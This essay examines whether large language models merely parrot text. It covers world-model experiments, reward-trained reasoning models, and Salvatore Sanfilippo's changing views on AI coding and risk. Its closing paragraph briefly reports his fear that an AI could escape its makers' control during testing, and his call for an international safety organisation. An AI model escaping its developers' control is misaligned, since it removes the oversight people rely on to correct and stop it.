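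They reasoned that someone who has grasped a law will use it when given a new task and a few examples. So they trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all nonsense. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

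Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. Their transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they gave it small new tasks that depended only on the board, it often failed to treat identical boards the same way or to tell different boards apart, especially boards that allowed the same next moves. They suggest that the network recovers "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal, and this is what next-token training rewards.

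The network in the orbit experiment isn't an LLM, but neither is Othello-GPT, so it would be unfair to dismiss the orbit result for that reason. Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values were, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to notice that it applied. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes a related gap. Even with strong hints about the layout of an unfamiliar space, frontier models did not reach full accuracy on tasks that depended on it.

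One result in Vafa and colleagues' own data weakens their negative finding. When they trained their Othello transformer to identify which colour had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for a network with no earlier training on the game. So it had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even if it didn't use that knowledge first on a new task.

The other is a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*. They point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It never formed a good map of space, and a network cannot learn an inverse-square law without distances. Liu and colleagues trained networks on plain numbers instead, adding noise to make the networks robust. When a network was given 100 past positions,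 probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). When it was given only two, they could read the force instead (about 0.999).

With the longer history, the network had arrived at something like Kepler's account of the orbits, and it predicted them more accurately than the network that encoded the force. An ellipse with the sun in the right place is a model of part of the world by any ordinary standard, though not the deepest one. Liu and colleagues count it as mere curve-fitting. Their evidence comes only from probes, and the networks may not use what the probes find.

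### What this does to the three claims

Claim (a), that LLMs only track which words follow which, is false unless it is read so loosely that it has no content. The Texas swap and the rhyme interventions cover few cases, but they are enough to refute (a) because it is a claim about everything LLMs do. The orbit result doesn't change this, because a network can have a shallow model, or several that disagree, and still have more than word statistics.

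Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* makes this argument from the rhymes, reasoning that a true parrot would contain something like a lookup table. A reader replied underneath that an LLM is still a lookup table because, without the random draw, the same input always gives the same output. But that is true of any machine that gives consistent answers, including a pocket calculator. Like "probabilistic", "lookup table" here describes the inputs and outputs, while the experiments examined the steps between them. The experiments provide less evidence about claim (b), since a line planned around "rabbit" may still be a recombination of old lines.

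The experiments above don't refute claim (c), that LLMs lack meaning because they learn from form alone. Bender could accept their results and still say that Haiku's pattern for Texas has no link to the actual state. When Sanfilippo says that LLMs represent the meaning of a prompt, he is right in the sense that a pattern inside the network plays the role of a meaning. But he hasn't shown that the pattern is about anything, and intervening on activations couldn't show that without a theory of what makes a pattern about something.

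Gyges replies with experimental evidence. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images organise things in similar ways, and that the similarity increases as the networks grow. This would be odd if text carried only surface patterns. The finding is a real problem for Bender and Koller's contention that text holds too little signal to recover what people were talking about, but less of one for their definition of meaning. A network could learn how things are related without knowing what they are, much as someone could draw an accurate map of a city from its bus timetables without knowing which city it was.

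I think that map is still a map of the city, because the timetables came from there. Most people who talk about Texas have never been to it either, and their words refer to it through other people's words.

Gyges also notes that much language is about other language. When a lawyer discusses the wording of a statute, the subject is itself text, which a text-only model may have read.

Training on images is a more direct answer to Bender. A model trained on captioned pictures can learn which ones show a coconut, and Bender has granted that this may count as a very thin sort of understanding. The Dallas and rhyme experiments used only text, so they don't show whether pictures contributed to Haiku's features for Texas.

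## Recombination, reasoning models and Sanfilippo's middle position

In the January 2024 post where he described a weak and patchy abstract model, Sanfilippo criticised both enthusiasts and sceptics. He wrote that many scientists had dismissed LLMs as slightly improved Markov chains, while much of the public credited them with supernatural powers. He thought LLMs could "at most, interpolate" in the space of their training data, and did even that imperfectly. But he also thought that a model able to interpolate freely between all the programs it had seen would replace 99% of programmers without ever producing anything truly new.

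This comes close to accepting claim (b), that LLMs can only recombine their training text. Sanfilippo disagreed with the sceptics about how much useful work recombination can do. He also wrote that nearly everyone had already retracted the parrot idea. In December 2025 he again said that people had abandoned it, but dated the change to that year. Bender still defends the idea.

### Two programs by GPT-4

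His favourite success was a short script. Sanfilippo rents out apartments, and he wanted average nightly prices for each month, net of cleaning costs. He pasted part of his booking file into GPT-4, explained the problem and got a program that worked first time. GPT-4 had surely seen similar programs, he argued, but almost certainly none that grouped this data in this way. That is good evidence against copying. It is no evidence against recombination, and he didn't offer it as any. (The script also prints a price of zero for months without bookings, which a careful programmer might have avoided.)

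GPT-4 did worse with a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item belongs to a set. To add an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one bit of the table to switch on. An item whose bits are all on is probably in the set, though other items may have switched them on. With n items, m bits and k hash functions, the rate of such false alarms is about

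(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

Sanfilippo asked for room for 100,000 strings and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. GPT-4's program correctly calculated that it needed about 6.2 bits per string and four hash functions. But it used only two, with a comment suggesting adding more if needed. By the formula, two ideal hash functions would give a rate of about 7.5%, so the program missed the 5% target.

Sanfilippo's main complaint was that the two functions were too alike, like those in a poorly written article on the subject. When he asked separately for a single function that could produce many unrelated hashes, GPT-4 wrote a noticeably better one. It could therefore solve this part of the problem, but hadn't used that solution in the full task. He blamed this on weak reasoning, made worse by poor sources.

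### What pre-training had already built

A year later, newer models reasoned much better, and some critics of LLMs said these were no longer just LLMs. In February 2025 antirez called this false. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from a Chinese company, still produced one token after another and had no separate machinery for symbolic logic. He also inferred that ordinary training on text must already have built the representations reasoning needs, because so little further training brought reasoning out.

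His better evidence is R1-Zero, a model related to R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that leads up to an answer. The researchers rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format and gave it no worked examples at this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

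The training method helps to explain why this points back to the original model. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and answer i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable. If one of four answers is right, it scores about 1.73 and the others score −0.58. If all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Rewards can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

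Sanfilippo's other evidence was an experiment in *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by Google's Gemini. Its score on 30 AIME problems rose from 26.7% to 50%. The researchers found that nearly half of Gemini's solutions were wrong, so the model seems to have learned a way of working more than a set of correct answers. The choice of examples mattered, though, since training on 1,000 random ones gave a score of only 36.7%.

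Muennighoff and colleagues only hypothesise that the ability was already present. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the result reveals reasoning "latent in pretrained weights". Sanfilippo's word was "hint", which suits the evidence better because the Qwen model had already been further trained to follow instructions.

A more direct test comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

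pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Models trained with rewards did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them.

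This supports Sanfilippo's inference from R1-Zero, although Yue and colleagues tested smaller models. It weakens his inference from s1, because they also found that a model can acquire new reasoning patterns by training on a stronger model's answers, and s1 learned from Gemini. If rewards only help a model find solutions it could already produce, its higher scores don't show that it has gone beyond its training text, which makes it harder to use reasoning models as evidence against claim (b).

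Cai and colleagues dispute that limit, but less than their title suggests. In their tests on five models, ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points, but each round included a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

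The most informative study, Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), used very small models whose training data the researchers controlled completely. They first trained the models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further training with rewards on problems of the same length improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. Training with rewards on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20, longer than any in training. But when the researchers moved the same kind of arithmetic to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school, rewards helped only if the earlier training had included some examples from that setting. About 1% of the earlier training data was enough, but 0.1% was not.

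So pre-training has to supply the parts, as Sanfilippo inferred, but a model can learn from rewards to build longer arguments from them than it could before. "Interpolate" is also a poor word for what the models do, because a problem with 18 operations doesn't lie between problems with 2 and 14.

### LeCun and the charge of lying

Sanfilippo was less careful in describing his opponents. In the April 2025 thread where he made his summarisation and logits arguments, he accused LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, of retreating to weaker claims whenever LLMs improved. By Sanfilippo's account, LeCun first described LLMs as something like a better Markov chain, then granted that there was more to them but said they could never solve novel problems. When reasoning models solved problems they had not seen, Sanfilippo said, LeCun claimed only that human-level AI would need something more.

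LeCun's record supports part of this. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move if someone pushes the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and he predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Later chatbots answered such questions easily, so his prediction failed in the same way as the one in Bender and Koller's story of the bear.

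The interview also counts against Sanfilippo's charge, because it shows that LeCun's main belief was already that learning from text alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. He did not invent this later to excuse a change of position. Failed examples should lower one's confidence in the belief, and it is fair to ask LeCun how many would be enough to reject it. But they don't refute it, especially as the leading models no longer learn from text alone.

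In December 2025 antirez wrote that some critics, whom he did not name, had excused their change of mind by saying that chain of thought had fundamentally changed what LLMs are. "They are lying," he said, arguing that the architecture and the next-token target were the same as before.

He is right about the architecture but wrong about the training target, at least for R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct answers regardless of the tokens that led to them. The s1 model fits his description better because it learned its chains of thought by next-token prediction.

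The critics can also reply, with good reason, that the same architecture can compute more if it writes down intermediate steps. A network with 60 layers can perform at most 60 layers of computation in a row before it must produce a token. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, each one becomes input to the first layer, so later computation can build on earlier results, and the longest possible sequence of computation grows to about 60,000 layers. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop, but the researchers added the word "Wait" to its text, and it recounted and found three. This method raised the model's AIME score from 50% to 56.7%. A majority vote over up to 64 separate answers from the original Qwen model still scored lower.

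Sanfilippo grants much of this in his explanation of chain of thought. He wrote that the intermediate text brings relevant concepts into the context, and that with rewards a model learns to choose tokens that move it towards a useful reply. Someone can therefore say honestly that LLMs are weak when they answer immediately and stronger when they write first. Refusing to call the stronger ones LLMs so that an old prediction comes out true would be evasive. Sanfilippo was right to object to that, but a person can be wrong, or even evasive, without lying.

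### Copying and remixing

In February 2026 antirez described an experiment that bears on claim (b). He had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write an emulator for the Z80, an old processor used in home computers such as the ZX Spectrum. One session gathered documentation from the web. He then deleted that session and started another, which had the documents but no internet access. Without his help, the second session wrote 1,200 lines of C in 20 to 30 minutes, and the code passed two demanding sets of tests. Afterwards he told new sessions of Claude Code and of OpenAI's Codex that the code was probably stolen, and asked them to compare it with the major existing emulators. They found no evidence of copying.

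The agent had added groups of instructions one at a time and fixed bugs as the tests exposed them, which doesn't look like reciting a stored program. Sanfilippo also pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude wrote a C compiler but failed at the assembler. The assembler is a mechanical component, and a model that only reproduced memorised code should have written it easily.

But Z80 emulators are common, and Claude's training data probably included many of them. Sanfilippo admitted that he had not found time for the obvious comparison, a run without documentation, which would have given some idea of how much the model had already learned in training. A test with an invented processor would be even stricter.

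He concluded that LLMs can reproduce texts that appear very often in their training data, but normally combine what they have learned into new code that uses familiar techniques. This view is close to Bender's "remix", and she could accept nearly all of it.

Her word is even harder to apply to a mathematical result from 2026. Claude found a solution to one of the computer scientist Donald Knuth's open problems. A person coached Claude and Knuth supplied the proof, so the result isn't the work of an LLM alone. But because the problem was open, Claude could hardly have copied the solution from its training text.

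Bender could still call the solution a remix, since it builds on ideas that mathematicians had already written down, but so does nearly any solution, including one by a person. If claim (b) means that LLMs produce only modest variations on what they have read, Knuth's problem is good evidence against it. If it means that they produce only results that known ideas and rules can lead to, it may be true, but it no longer sets an important limit. The same is true of Sanfilippo's "at most, interpolate". As late as December 2025 he wrote that LLMs had not had their "move 37", the startlingly original move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016, though he doubted that this was impossible.

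Reward training makes (b) harder to defend for another reason. When a program checks its answers, the model learns which combinations work, and for a new problem that information may not be anywhere in the training text.

The models are still uneven. When Sanfilippo built a ZX Spectrum emulator, the agent got the timing of cassette loading wrong, in a task where it couldn't easily watch the screen. In mid-2026 he wrote that AI-written software still fell short of the best hand-written code in structure and economy, though it usually beat decent hand-written code if someone managed the work well. These limits should restrain enthusiasts, but they don't support (b), because a system can make frequent mistakes and still produce something new.

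### How his view moved

In early 2025 Sanfilippo was still cautious about what AI had achieved. He wrote that it helped him daily but, with rare exceptions such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, had not fundamentally advanced human knowledge. He considered investment in AI a bet on its future. If AI improved only a little, he thought, it might not be worth the lost jobs.

That May, Sanfilippo complained that balanced conversation about AI had become impossible, and described a bug he had worked on in Redis. He had to check that every link from A to B in a large graph had a matching link back, and his first solution doubled the loading time from about 45 seconds to 90. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could only suggest sorting the links to search them faster. Sanfilippo thought of turning each link into a number, the same in both directions, and combining the numbers with XOR, which cancels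 out equal values. If every link has a match, the result is zero. Gemini helped him find weaknesses in early versions of the idea, but the idea was his, and he concluded that LLMs were still far behind human creativity. One anecdote isn't enough to support that conclusion, though it does illustrate the gap he saw between LLMs and people.

Antirez stated a middle position most clearly in July 2025, when he ended a post with "In medio stat virtus", Latin for "virtue stands in the middle". He was advising programmers to mostly refuse "vibe coding", in which an LLM writes a whole program with little supervision, but not to avoid LLMs out of ideology. He promised to be the first to switch to agents once they did superb work alone.

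Sanfilippo changed his position about six months later. In January 2026 he wrote that it no longer made sense to write the code yourself for most projects, except for fun. Claude Code had reproduced his recent work on Redis in about 20 minutes from his design document. He now considered systems programming particularly well suited to LLMs, although he had found GPT-4 almost useless for this low-level work in 2024.

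He still wanted a person in charge of the design. In July 2026 antirez judged LLMs very good at writing locally optimal code and "worse (but improving)" with big ideas. He still read all the AI-written code for Redis, out of respect for its users, but thought this mostly pointless and expected the newest models to catch more errors than he would. That month he compared the programmer's new role to that of Linus Torvalds, who directs Linux kernel development and leaves most of the code to others. This is a middle position between writing everything by hand and leaving everything to AI, but it relies on AI much more than his advice of a year earlier did.

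"Middle ground" fits Sanfilippo's views on where AI is heading less well. In the second half of 2025 he noted that experts had erred badly in both directions, and he called a plateau "possible and very credible". In December he wrote that LLMs might reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, without a fundamentally new paradigm. The two statements are compatible because both concern what is possible, but the second clearly conflicts with the view that LLMs are a dead end.

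His view of the danger of AI changed most. In early 2025 he called existential risks "real, though minimal". By December he was calling the avoidance of extinction the fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years, though he said so in a single sentence and did not defend it. He gave his reasons in July 2026, in a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Antirez argued that the first serious accident would probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff were testing a new model. He feared most that a few individuals would use AI to make something like an enhanced virus, or that an AI would escape its makers' control. He therefore wanted an international safety organisation, so that no company would judge alone whether its model is safe enough. He also considered the people who might die if delay held back medical advances. He is more balanced than many people who warn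 of extinction, but he agrees with them that the danger is serious.
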